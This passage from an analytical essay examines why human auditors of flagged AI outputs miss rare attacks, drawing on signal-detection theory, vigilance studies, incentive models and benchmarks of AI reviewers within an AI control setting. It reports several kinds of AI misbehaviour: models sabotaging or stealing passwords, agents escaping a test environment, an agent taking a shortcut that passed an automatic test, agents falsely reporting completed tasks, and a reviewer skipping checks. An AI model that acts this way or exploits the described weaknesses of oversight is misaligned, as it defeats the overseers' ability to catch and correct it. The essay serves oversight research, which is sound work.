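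The low-prevalence effect partly overlaps with the decline in vigilance that Mackworth studied. Rarity also lowers detection in vigilance tasks, and according to the National Academies chapter, detection often declines over a watch because people require stronger evidence before reporting a signal, perhaps as they gradually learn how rare signals are. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, compared prevalences of 10% and 50% in 60 members of the public and traced most misses of rare targets to lapses of attention. If lapses also cause most misses at prevalences of 1% and below, the low-prevalence effect has more in common with Mackworth's problem than the two-threshold account suggests, and breaks or more varied work might help after all.

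### What this predicts for people who audit AI

None of these experiments involved people auditing AI. Those who expect rarity to weaken human audits are extrapolating from other kinds of inspection, as Evans and colleagues do when they mention airport baggage and checks for metal fatigue in bridges. They argue that the effect appears in amateurs and experts, in games and hospitals, and with targets as different as letters and tumours, so it would be surprising if people who read AI outputs were exempt.

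In the running example, about 0.8% of the items in the audit queue are attacks. That is close to the 1% prevalence at which volunteers missed 30% of tools and radiologists missed 30% of cancers. If rarity itself causes misses, a developer should expect auditors to do worse in a real queue than in any test where attacks are common. Even the 51% hit rate that Shenoy and colleagues measured would then be optimistic, because half of the items in their test were sabotaged.

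Both parts of the two-threshold account have plausible counterparts in auditing. An auditor reading a long record of an agent's actions might skim the second half because the first half was fine, which corresponds to early quitting. Or the auditor might read the incriminating line, find it odd, and put it down to an honest mistake, because every odd line so far has turned out to be one. An auditor who assumes that a strange output is innocent will nearly always be right, and Evans and colleagues describe such caution about rare events as sensible in most of life.

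The results from the phone game make the prediction considerably more pessimistic. Attacks vary, and an auditor who has learned to recognise a stolen password may not recognise a subtly falsified experiment. If the eight flagged attacks in the example are all of different kinds, each kind makes up about 0.1% of the queue. Players found items that rare only 27% of the time. If auditors did no better, the developer would catch 2.2 of the original 10 attacks, compared with 7.4 at a hit rate of 93%. The chance of catching at least one of two attempts would fall from 93% to 39%. To deter a model that stands to lose nine times what it could gain, auditors would have to read 46% of the queue instead of 13%.

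Finding ordinary problems in the queue would not help auditors notice rare attacks. Like the players of *Airport Scanner*, auditors who deal with confused or overeager agents all day will feel that they are finding plenty. A team could have an excellent record of catching careless code and leaked data and still be poor at recognising deliberate sabotage, which it may never have seen.

A larger audit budget would not necessarily solve the problem. Suppose the developer hires five times as many auditors and lowers the suspicion score needed to enter the queue, so that the monitor flags 9 of the 10 attacks but also 5% of the harmless outputs. The queue grows from about 1,000 items to about 5,000, and queue prevalence falls from 0.8% to less than 0.2%. With a hit rate of 70%, the smaller team caught an average of 5.6 of the 8 attacks in its queue. If the greater rarity of attacks pushes the larger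 team's hit rate below about 62%, it will catch fewer attacks than the smaller team did.

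## The case that auditors shift their threshold and can shift it back

Auditors who miss more attacks when attacks are rare may have kept their sensitivity (d′) and only raised their criterion (c). If so, the problem is easier to fix, because training people to be more sensitive is slow. The criterion depends on how often auditors expect to find an attack and how serious they think each kind of mistake is, and an employer can influence both. Raising the criterion is also, up to a point, the correct response when attacks are rare.

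### The best criterion when attacks are rare

Suppose an auditor wants to keep the total cost of their mistakes as low as possible. Let p be the queue prevalence and x the amount of evidence in an item. Passing an attack costs a miss, and reporting a harmless item costs a false alarm. The auditor should report the item when the expected cost of passing it is higher than the expected cost of reporting it, which happens when

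p × A(x) × cost of a miss > (1 − p) × H(x) × cost of a false alarm

Here A(x) and H(x) are the heights at x of the attack curve and the harmless curve, centred as before on +d′/2 and −d′/2. Most of the terms cancel when we divide one by the other:

A(x)/H(x) = exp[(x + d′/2)²/2 − (x − d′/2)²/2] = exp(d′x)

Putting this into the inequality and taking logarithms gives the value of x above which the auditor should report, which is the best criterion:

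c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

If half of the items are attacks and both mistakes are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and so is c. If 1% are attacks, there are 99 harmless items for each attack. With a d′ of 3, c is ln(99)/3, or 1.53, and an ideal observer's hit rate is Φ(1.5 − 1.53), or 49%.

This auditor's criterion minimises the total number of mistakes, even though about half the attacks get through. In 1,000 items with 10 attacks, the auditor makes about six mistakes, five of them misses. An auditor who kept the criterion at 0 would miss fewer than one attack but raise about 66 false alarms.

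If a miss is instead 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the difference in severity cancels out the rarity of attacks, so c returns to 0 and misses fall to 7%. The table shows both cases for auditors of different ability at a prevalence of 1%.

| d′ | Best hit rate, equal costs | Best hit rate, miss costs 99 times as much | False-alarm rate in the second case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 98% | 2% |
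| 3 | 49% | 93% | 7% |
| 2 | 10% | 84% | 16% |
| 1 | almost 0% | 69% | 31% |

Rarity matters more when auditors are less able to tell attacks from harmless items. An auditor with a d′ of 1 who treats all mistakes alike should report practically nothing, because almost any report they made would be wrong. Moving the criterion is also a poor remedy when sensitivity is low. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors had a d′ of about 0.5, and at that level, catching 93% of attacks would mean also reporting about 84% of harmless items.

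In the running example, with 8 attacks among 1,008 items, auditors with a d′ of 3 who treated both mistakes as equally bad would catch 3.7 of the 8. A criterion of 0 is best for them only if a miss is 125 times as bad as a false alarm. If a false alarm wastes a day of investigation, a missed attack would have to do as much damage as losing 125 days, and successful sabotage could easily do more. At a ratio of 1,000 to one, the best criterion is about −0.7, at which auditors recognise 99% of attacks but also report 21% of the harmless items. A developer unwilling to carry out the resulting 210 or so pointless investigations per queue is in effect choosing a lower hit rate.

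People seem to fall short of the equal-cost ideal. Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers missed 30% of tools at a prevalence of 1%. If their d′ was 3, their criterion was about 1, or two thirds of the best value for someone who treats both mistakes alike. *False feedback increases detection of low-prevalence targets in visual search* suggests that this happens because people try to make about as many misses as false alarms. At a prevalence of 50%, this habit produces a criterion of 0. At 1%, with the same d′, it produces a criterion of about 1.2 and a miss rate of 37%, which is closer to the volunteers' results than the equal-cost ideal is. Someone who balances mistakes this way is not weighing their costs, so explaining that a miss would be disastrous might not change what they do.

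### What happens to sensitivity

The most comprehensive test of the threshold view is the meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues, which pools 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compares a search in which targets appeared 1% to 30% of the time with one in which they appeared 40% to 60% of the time. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two conditions as a multiple of the typical spread between people.

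For the criterion, g was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The negative sign means that people demanded more evidence when targets were rare, and the difference is very large by the standards of psychology. For sensitivity, g was 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37), so there was no reliable change. Caruso and colleagues also estimated the range in which the results of future studies should fall. For the criterion, this range was entirely negative, from −3.50 to −0.10. For sensitivity, it ran from −0.66 to 0.92, so individual studies may well find a loss or a gain.

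The criterion shift did not differ reliably between professionals and novices or between medical images and other material. It grew with the difference in prevalence, and it was almost one unit of g larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. Summaries at the end of a block of trials made no reliable difference, but all the evidence on them came from one publication.

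Most of the low-prevalence conditions lay between 2% and 5%, and very few were below 1%, where audit queues are likely to be. This gap matters because the shape of the relationship between prevalence and the threshold shift is uncertain. Within their range, Caruso and colleagues found that the shift grew roughly linearly with the difference in prevalence. If that pattern continued, a fall from 1% to 0.1% would add only about 0.05 to g, because the difference is less than one percentage point. An ideal observer's criterion instead depends on the logarithm of the odds, so the same fall would raise the best criterion from 1.53 to 2.30 and cut the hit rate from 49% to 21%. Mitroff and Biggs' phone-game data, which extend to such low frequencies, look closer to the logarithmic pattern.

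Smaller studies also tended to report larger shifts, which could be because journals were less willing to publish small studies that found little. Caruso and colleagues think that real differences between the experiments are a more likely cause, and that unpublished results could hardly cancel out an effect this large. Their argument is convincing about whether the shift exists, but less so about its size. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 qualifying comparisons because the publications did not report enough data.

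A more awkward problem concerns d′ itself, which assumes that attacks and harmless items vary equally. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, note that recent experiments on prevalence favour a different measure, d_a, with a slope of 0.6. A slope of 0.6 means that the targets vary about 1.7 times as much as the harmless items. If z(x) is the inverse of Φ, an observer whose ability stays the same then moves along the line

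z(hit rate) = constant + 0.6 × z(false-alarm rate)

In the earlier example, the auditor's hits fell from 93% to 69% and false alarms from 7% to 0.6%, while d′ stayed at 3. With a slope of 0.6, an auditor who had only raised their threshold would still catch 82% of attacks at the lower false-alarm rate. The drop from 82% to 69% would be a real loss of ability, even though d′ had not changed. A steady d′ is therefore weaker evidence for the threshold view than it first appears, at least for tasks that resemble baggage screening. The radiologists in Evans and colleagues' hospital study seemed to lose some sensitivity even as measured by d′.

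### Misses that people can take back

The most optimistic version of the threshold view is that people often see the rare target but answer too fast. Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), asked 20 young adults to look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothing and birds. Tools appeared in 50%, 10% or 2% of the displays. Half of the volunteers could press an extra key to reverse their previous answer after the next display had appeared.

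Volunteers without the correction key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as prevalence fell, while those with it missed 4%, 10% and 10%. Before their corrections, the second group had missed 8%, 19% and 27%, much like the first, so having the key did not make them search more carefully. They used it almost entirely to take back misses. Even the volunteers without the key slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that the volunteers had noticed many of the rare tools but, after a long run of "no" answers, had pressed "no" again before they could act on what they saw.

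The experiment had only ten people in each group and 20 rare tools for each person. Misses with the key still rose from 4% to 10%, but ten people are too few to tell whether that rise was due to chance.

Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe replied in 2009 with three experiments, which Caruso and colleagues include in their analysis. People searching realistic X-ray images of luggage kept missing rare targets even when they could correct their answers. Similarly, people judging whether two photographs showed the same face still often missed rare mismatches when they could change an answer, had to say how certain they were, or could look at the pair again. Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, explain the conflicting findings by the difficulty of the search. People can correct many of their misses in simple searches, but not in harder ones such as baggage screening.

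Auditing is closer to the hard searches. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers took less than three seconds a display, and they doubted that hasty answers explain misses in radiology, where a reader may spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image. An auditor who spends ten minutes on an item is even less likely to press the wrong key out of habit. Letting auditors reopen an item they have just passed takes almost no effort and would catch the occasional slip. But an auditor who has read a piece of sabotage and taken it for an honest mistake will correct the error only if something makes them doubt their first reading.

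### Finding more of what has become rare

Rarity can also move the criterion the other way. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, blue dots became rare after the first 200, and these students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple. This widening of a category as its members become rarer is called *prevalence-induced concept change*.

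The students still widened the category when the researchers told them that blue dots would definitely become rarer, and when the researchers asked and paid them to be consistent. It made no difference whether the decline was gradual or sudden. When blue dots became more common instead, people narrowed the category.

The last of the seven studies comes closest to auditing, because people judged written text. Participants acted as members of an ethics board and read 240 scientific study proposals that other people had rated from very ethical to very unethical. When unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones. An auditor in the same position would start to report clumsy but innocent outputs that they once passed.

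The formula for the best criterion gives the opposite result, since a smaller p always makes c larger. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* (2025), point out that models of categorisation designed to minimise errors also favour the category that has become more common. A small neural network they trained on sequences in which one category became rare did the same. A leading explanation for the human result is that people judge each item by comparing it with others they have seen recently. After a long run of purple dots, a bluish-purple dot looks blue. In support of this, Albrecht and Spektor cite a finding that the effect shrinks or disappears if the rare category is also extended to include more extreme examples, so that the ambiguous items keep their relative position.

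### How feedback changes the direction

People in Levari and colleagues' experiments never learned whether their answers were right, whereas people in many visual search experiments find out after each trial. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference explained the contradiction. Volunteers judged 600 coloured dots with feedback and 600 without it. In each set, blue dots made up half of the first 200 and a tenth of the rest. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue if they got feedback and more if they didn't. A second experiment, with shapes that ranged from bumpy to rounded, gave similar results. Sensitivity changed little in either experiment.

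Lyu and colleagues suggest that people track how often they say "yes" and, if they get feedback, their errors as well. When targets become rare, people without feedback notice that they are saying "no" more often, suspect that they have become too strict, and start saying "yes" more readily. Feedback has the opposite effect because it shows them mostly false alarms. Someone with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 0 who judges 1,000 items makes about 33 misses and 33 false alarms if half of the items are targets. If a tenth are targets, the same person, with the same d′ and criterion, makes about 7 misses and 60 false alarms. Nine out of ten corrections then concern false alarms, so the natural response is to say "yes" less often.

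A change of threshold alone does not explain some of the misses. When targets were rare, people who received feedback sometimes rejected even the bluest dots, which should have been well above any reasonable threshold. Hasty key presses probably do not explain this, because people did not make the same mistake when they did the task without any earlier feedback. Lyu and colleagues think people may have been deciding too quickly, as Wolfe and Van Wert's two-threshold account would suggest.

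Feedback seems to matter in tasks beyond judging dots and shapes. In Cox (2026), *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, about 100 people with feedback and about 100 without it searched for a T among Ls, at prevalences of 80% and 20%. When targets were rare, people with feedback missed more of them. People without feedback missed no more than when targets were common, but raised more false alarms. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, found that people missed more of the rare mismatched faces only if they received feedback. Without it, they missed slightly fewer and raised more false alarms. *When experience does not promote expertise* tested security professionals on fake identity documents and found that feedback also worsened their performance when fakes were rare.

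Widening the category is the less dependable of the two effects. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked 25 novices and 21 people from medical laboratories to pick out abnormal white blood cells, whose prevalence fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report an abnormal cell, though the professionals changed less than the novices. Without feedback, neither group changed its criterion reliably in either direction. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from earlier work that people widen a category most readily when it has no clear boundary, as with "blue" or "unethical", and when they don't know how common its members are.

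The second condition matters because people who know that targets are rare can become reluctant to report them even without feedback. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe cite an earlier experiment with the same kind of cells, in which both experts and novices became reluctant after learning the prevalence at the start of each block. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback either, but they warned their volunteers that tools would be rare, and those without a correction key still missed more tools as the tools became rarer. The radiologists in the hospital study knew from long experience that few of their patients had cancer. Feedback therefore seems to matter mainly because people learn from it how rare the targets are.

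### Auditors who seldom learn whether they were right

Nobody can tell an auditor after every item whether the answer was correct. *When experience does not promote expertise* points out that security checks would not need a human screener if anyone already knew the truth. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect for workplaces with little feedback. This does not show that auditors are safe from the effect, or that they will become more suspicious as attacks become rarer.

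But auditors usually know that attacks are rare and that the monitor flags mostly harmless outputs, and many presumably doubt that the model is scheming at all. That makes them more like the radiologists than like Levari and colleagues' students. In one experiment without feedback, instructions that led people to expect fewer targets were enough on their own to make them search less thoroughly and miss more. They then found fewer targets, which seemed to confirm their expectation. Similarly, an auditor who passes attacks because they believe the model is harmless will build up a record that supports that belief.

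The feedback that auditors do receive is also one-sided. Somebody investigates the items they report and may tell them the result, but they normally hear nothing more about the items they pass. In the running example, an auditor with a d′ of 3 and a criterion of 0 learns that about 67 of the 74 items they reported were harmless. They also miss about half an attack per queue on average, and probably never find out. If people become stricter because most of the errors they see are false alarms, auditors have even more reason to do so than volunteers with full feedback, who also hear about their misses. This is an inference, since Lyu and colleagues noted in 2021 that the effects of partial feedback were unknown.

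Auditors who receive no results might drift the other way, particularly because "attack" has no sharp boundary. Judging whether a fault in code was deliberate is more like judging whether a proposal is ethical than whether a bag contains a gun. Suppose such auditors lower their criterion from 0 to −0.5. With a d′ of 3, they recognise 98% of attacks instead of 93%, but false alarms rise from about 67 to about 159 per 1,000 harmless items. That may be worthwhile for a developer afraid of sabotage. The lower criterion is unlikely to last, though, because somebody has to investigate the extra reports, and auditors who learn the results have a reason to raise it again.

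A widening category would also make the number of reports misleading. Levari and colleagues suggest that people who work to reduce a problem may fail to notice their success because they count milder and milder cases. If a developer retrained a model so that it attacked less often, auditors might report as many suspicious outputs as before, and the developer could wrongly conclude that the training had failed. If auditors had become more reluctant to report outputs, reports would fall even if the model attacked just as often. The developer therefore can't tell from the number of reports alone whether the model is attacking less often.

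Auditors may keep the threshold they learn in training for some time. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe gave some of their novices a set of cells with feedback, ending with a long run in which abnormal cells were rare. The novices then judged 120 cells without feedback, half of which were abnormal. Their criterion was 0.83 at the start and 0.91 at the end, so they stayed strict even though abnormal cells had become common again. The professionals did not adjust either. An auditor trained on a realistic queue, where attacks are very rare, might likewise fail to adjust if a model started to attack often.

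The same persistence is the main reason to think an employer can move the criterion back. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, found that a block of rare targets with feedback left people more reluctant to report a target in the next block. According to Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, a block of common targets with feedback had the opposite effect. Several proposed remedies, including seeded attacks, rely on this principle. Blocks without feedback did not reliably influence what people did next. Months of ordinary auditing without feedback are therefore unlikely to correct a criterion that is already too high.

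## The case that people should carry less of the checking

People have little reason to read closely when almost nothing they read is an attack, and an auditor's criterion makes no difference to an item the auditor has barely read. Some researchers therefore consider human audit a weak last line of defence and would move much of the checking elsewhere, though they disagree about where. Economists who study how to pay people for checking AI argue that vigilance becomes too expensive as AI improves, and advise employers to ask for judgment instead of constant monitoring. Researchers who have watched people supervise AI agents want the companies that build and use the agents to take on more of the burden, but insist that people are still necessary. A third proposal would give most of the reading to *AI reviewers*, models that examine an item in depth as a human auditor would, whereas the trusted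 monitor only scores it for suspicion.

### Why vigilance gets more expensive

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described the cost problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) generalizes Bastani and Cachon's model.

In a simplified form, a company pays someone to check an AI model's answers, a share p of which are wrong. Checking an answer carefully takes the person time and attention worth k, and corrects a share h of the errors. Passing the answer on unread takes no effort. The company can't see whether the person checked, so it pays a bonus B whenever the final answer is right.

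Someone who never checks still earns the bonus whenever the AI was right, which happens with probability 1 − p. Someone who always checks earns it with probability 1 − p + ph. Checking therefore adds B × p × h to the person's expected pay, and is worth the trouble only if

B ≥ k/(p × h)

If a check takes ten minutes and the person's time is worth $60 an hour, k is $10. If h is 93%, the bonus per right answer has to be about $108 when the AI errs 10% of the time, $1,075 when it errs 1%, and $10,750 when it errs 0.1%. The company pays this bonus on nearly every answer, mostly for work the AI did.

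Auditors are in the same position. In the running example, an auditor who passes every item without reading it is right 99.2% of the time. A bonus for correct verdicts would have to be about $1,350 an item to make ten minutes of reading worth the auditor's time. That comes to nearly $1.4 million for a queue that costs about $10,000 in ordinary wages.

Yin and colleagues let the person choose any level of effort, where each extra bit is more burdensome and achieves less. They prove that if pay rises linearly with the number of right answers, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. Under more elaborate rules that depend only on which answers are right, pay must still grow without limit as errors vanish, although the proven minimum grows only with the logarithm of 1/p.

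The model assumes that people care only about pay and effort, know how rare errors are, and cannot be fined. Professional pride or the fear of dismissal could keep an auditor reading for much less money. The model also assumes that pay depends on whether the final answer is right, regardless of who made it right, and this assumption fits audits worst. A developer knows which items an auditor reported, so it could pay a bounty only for confirmed attacks. Each bounty would still have to be about $1,350, but the developer would pay only seven or eight per queue, about $10,000 in all.

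A bounty tempts auditors to report everything unless they are penalized for false alarms, and it motivates only people who believe there are attacks to find. With one attack in 12,500 items, the bounty would have to be about $134,000, and an auditor who doubts that the model is scheming might not read the items even for that much. Yin and colleagues would instead plant known errors and pay people for finding them, so the incentive depends on how many errors the company plants.

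A better monitor also makes it cheaper to keep reviewers vigilant. The paradox arises because the AI whose work people check makes fewer errors, whereas a better monitor raises the share of attacks in the queue that people review. If the monitor flagged only 0.1% of harmless outputs, the bonus per correct verdict would fall to about $145.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, Bastani and Cachon think a rational company may respond to the paradox by delaying its use of advanced AI, by relying on the AI alone and accepting occasional failures, or by choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people alert. They advise using AI that is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, so that people know where to look. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when an AI model gives a confident prediction. The best policy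 in the study was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. A developer that audits only flagged outputs already does something similar.

Even someone who cares about the company's costs as much as their own may stop checking. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models such a person. In one example, finding an error that is there takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten minutes, and missing it costs ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of items contain an error. Above that break-even rate,

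best hit rate = 1 − break-even rate / actual error rate

Reviewers who use their time in the best way catch 92% of errors if a tenth of items contain one, 58% if one in 50 does, and 15% if one in 100 does. At the 0.8% prevalence of the running example, the best policy is not to read the queue at all. These reviewers would miss a larger share of errors as errors became rarer, much as in the low-prevalence effect, but only because they were using their time sensibly. If missing an attack were as bad as losing 150 hours instead of ten, however, the same person should spend about 13 minutes on each item and would catch 93% of the attacks.

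### Responsibility without the means to use it

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) focus more on whether people can supervise AI agents at all than on motivation. They draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In their view, putting a person "in the loop" achieves little unless that person knows what the system can and can't do, can see what it is doing, can control it, and can step in before damage spreads. Companies tend to provide pause buttons and approval prompts, which are easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done.

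In one of their examples, five cooperating agents had to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take almost half an hour, three times as long as an auditor spends on an item in the running example.

In another case, the laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent was supposed to average each fly's data and then combine the averages. Instead it used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to be close to the average, so the results passed the laboratory's automatic test. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

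Passi and Singh worry that people in such jobs become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real chance of preventing. They want builders to let users click on part of an output to see the steps behind it, and to provide practical ways to restrict an agent before it starts. They want the organisations that use agents to secure access to the records, to decide in advance who may halt an agent or revoke its credentials, and to give those people time and training. But they expect even very good agents to fail sometimes, and think human oversight will always be necessary.

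Their evidence comes mainly from one laboratory and concerns honest shortcuts, not sabotage. The fruit fly case also supports human audits, because experts found the problem by reading the record. But those experts had a good idea of the correct method and enough time to reconstruct what the agent did, advantages that an auditor with ten minutes per item may not have.

Unlike any kind of audit, restrictions on what an agent can do work equally well however rare attacks are. An agent with no access to a password can't steal it, whether it would have tried once a day or once in ten years. But restrictions do little to prevent harm done within permitted work, such as falsifying an experiment, and tight ones make an agent less useful. Restrictions can also fail, as OpenAI found when its agents escaped from a test environment.

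### How much AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers avoid some of the problems of human auditors. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) describes the human decline in vigilance as a matter of attention and physiology with no obvious counterpart in a language model. A developer can also give each item to a fresh copy of the reviewer, so that no copy is influenced by thousands of earlier harmless items. And the developer can see how much checking the reviewer does, which removes the hidden effort that the contracting paradox depends on.

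Lijo tested how an AI reviewer uses its effort. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short briefs, each containing nine financial figures, three for each of three companies. Some briefs contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or with two digits swapped. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups were enough to check every figure.

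Lijo tested the reviewer on 25 faulty briefs at each fixed number of lookups. It caught none of the errors with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The reviewer chose its lookups fairly well, since a single random lookup would have checked the incorrect figure only about 15% of the time.

In a second experiment, the reviewer decided for itself how much to check, after learning what share of briefs contained an error. The instructions counted a lookup as three minutes and a missed error as ten hours, so a full check was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were faulty. The reviewer checked much more when the stated error rate was higher, but it almost always checked either everything or nothing. At a rate of 2%, it looked up nothing in about three quarters of reviews. At 5%, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and from 10% upwards it did so in all of them.

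The reviewer was therefore easy to mislead. When 30% of briefs were faulty but the instructions gave the rate as 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. When it was given the true rate, no finished brief contained one. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the track record as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer noted that the 3% figure was unverified and then checked nothing.

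An AI reviewer that learns that attacks are very rare might likewise decide that they aren't worth looking for. But the developer can require all nine lookups and count them afterwards, whereas a human auditor's attention is much harder to require or measure. The experiment doesn't show whether rarity affects an AI reviewer in any other way, because the 2% condition contained no faulty briefs and the 5% condition contained only one. It also tested a single model on a task with a complete list of things to check, which doesn't exist for code or research that may contain sabotage.

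Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, set a more open-ended task. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers, half from astrophysics and half from machine learning, and gave AI reviewers both the altered papers and clean copies. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems such as contradictions, and ranged from subtle to blatant. In the table, the false-positive rate is the share of a reviewer's criticisms of the clean copies that automatic checks and panels of AI judges found clearly wrong.

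| Reviewer | Errors detected, astrophysics | Errors detected, machine learning | False positives, astrophysics | False positives, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical, several models with tools | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, detailed instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4% | 13.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, detailed instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2% | 11.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed instructions | 37.3% | 51.1% | 5.6% | 22.7% |
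| GPT-5.5, one-sentence instruction | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence instruction | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0% | 3.5% |

The best AI reviewers in the benchmark found most of the errors, including 57% to 73% of the subtle ones. But results varied greatly with the choice of model and instructions, and two smaller models trained to review papers found less than 3%. AI reviewers therefore have no single hit rate, and neither do people. Shenoy and colleagues' auditors recognised 51% of sabotage at one threshold, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors caught only a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The tasks are too different to say whether people or AI reviewers are better.

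The low false-positive rates are also less useful for audits than they look. Skepthical, which Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, made 106 criticisms of the 15 clean astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and few were clearly wrong. Real work contains many faults, and a reviewer that lists seven genuine ones in every harmless item doesn't show which items are attacks. The benchmark also doesn't show how the reviewers would do in a queue where attacks are rare, because three quarters of its copies contained planted errors.

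AI reviewers raise many false alarms, just as monitors do. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested AI tools that look for invented references in scientific papers. If 2% of references are invented, which the study describes as realistic, only one in every six to ten references flagged by even the best tools is actually invented.

An AI reviewer could still shorten the queue before people see it. Suppose one reads all 1,008 items in the running example and passes on 80% of the attacks and 5% of the harmless items. The human auditors then receive about 56 items, 6.4 of which are attacks on average, so attacks rise from 0.8% of the queue to about 11%. If the auditors did as well as Wolfe and colleagues' volunteers at similar prevalences, their miss rate would fall from 30% to 16%. They would catch almost as many attacks as they would without the AI reviewer, 5.4 instead of 5.6, and the reading would take them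 a little over one day instead of 21.

### When the reviewer and the monitor make the same mistakes

That calculation assumes that the AI reviewer can clear most of the harmless outputs that the monitor flagged. If the same harmless oddities make both models suspicious, the reviewer will send far more than 5% of these outputs on to people, and the queue will stay long. Shared blind spots would do more damage if the developer also used the reviewer to read the roughly 99,000 outputs that the monitor did not flag. A reviewer with an 80% hit rate would catch an average of 1.6 of the two attacks among them if its misses were independent of the monitor's, but neither if it missed the same things.

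AI models do tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine AI judges from seven model families, and the panel did not do meaningfully better than its best member. The study uses a standard statistical formula to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth:

effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges, a correlation of 0.44 reduces the effective number to two. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between two different kinds of AI judge.

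The overlap is far from complete, however. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two separate reviews by that model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by it and one by another developer's model found 56.7%. This was not significantly better than two reviews by the other developer's model, so the second model may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was different.

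Reviewers that gather different evidence may overlap less in the errors they catch. Zubeldia and colleagues compared Skepthical with Claude Code, an agent that can write and run programs. Skepthical did best on citation errors in astrophysics because it always fetched and read the cited papers, and Claude Code did best on numerical errors because it ran calculations. For both kinds of error, the two systems' catches were almost uncorrelated, even though Skepthical relies partly on the same Claude model.

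The second check can be a small program instead of a language model. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that wrongly report completing a task. When each method could flag 5% of the records for people to review, a small program trained on the wording of the records found 51% of the false reports, and the best AI judge found 6%. The AI judges gave too much weight to the agents' confident statements that the work was done. A second judge of the same kind would probably have been misled too.

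### What would be left for people to do

If people read only the items that AI reviewers pass on to them, they never find out what the reviewers missed, so somebody also has to read a sample of the items that the reviewers cleared. Under a statistical rule that Lijo applies to unchecked AI work, a developer that wants to be 95% confident that fewer than one cleared item in 1,000 is an attack needs to check about 3,000 of them and find them all harmless. At ten minutes each, this would take one person about three months, assuming that person recognises every attack. Auditors who recognise 70% of attacks would need to read about 4,300 items. Almost all of these would be harmless, and people seem to miss the most attacks when attacks are rare. A developer that uses human audits to show that its AI reviewers work is therefore still exposed to the weaknesses of human audits.

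An AI reviewer can establish that a figure is wrong or that a file is missing, but people would still have to judge whether the model did it deliberately, whether to withdraw the model, and whether to stop training its successors. Bastani and Cachon would keep this kind of work for people, and Passi and Singh want organisations to settle who has the authority to do it before anything goes wrong.

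The people who decide need enough skill to assess the evidence themselves, and they may lose that skill if AI does most of the reading. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models how people's ability to work without AI fades as the AI becomes more reliable, because they learn mainly from the cases in which it fails. In its radiology example, a department that wanted to preserve this ability would have to let its radiologists read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the AI. If auditing is at all similar, a developer that cuts its auditors' reading from 1,008 items to 56 would have to use much of the time saved to keep them in practice.

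## Whether auditors of AI outputs work under the conditions that produce the effect

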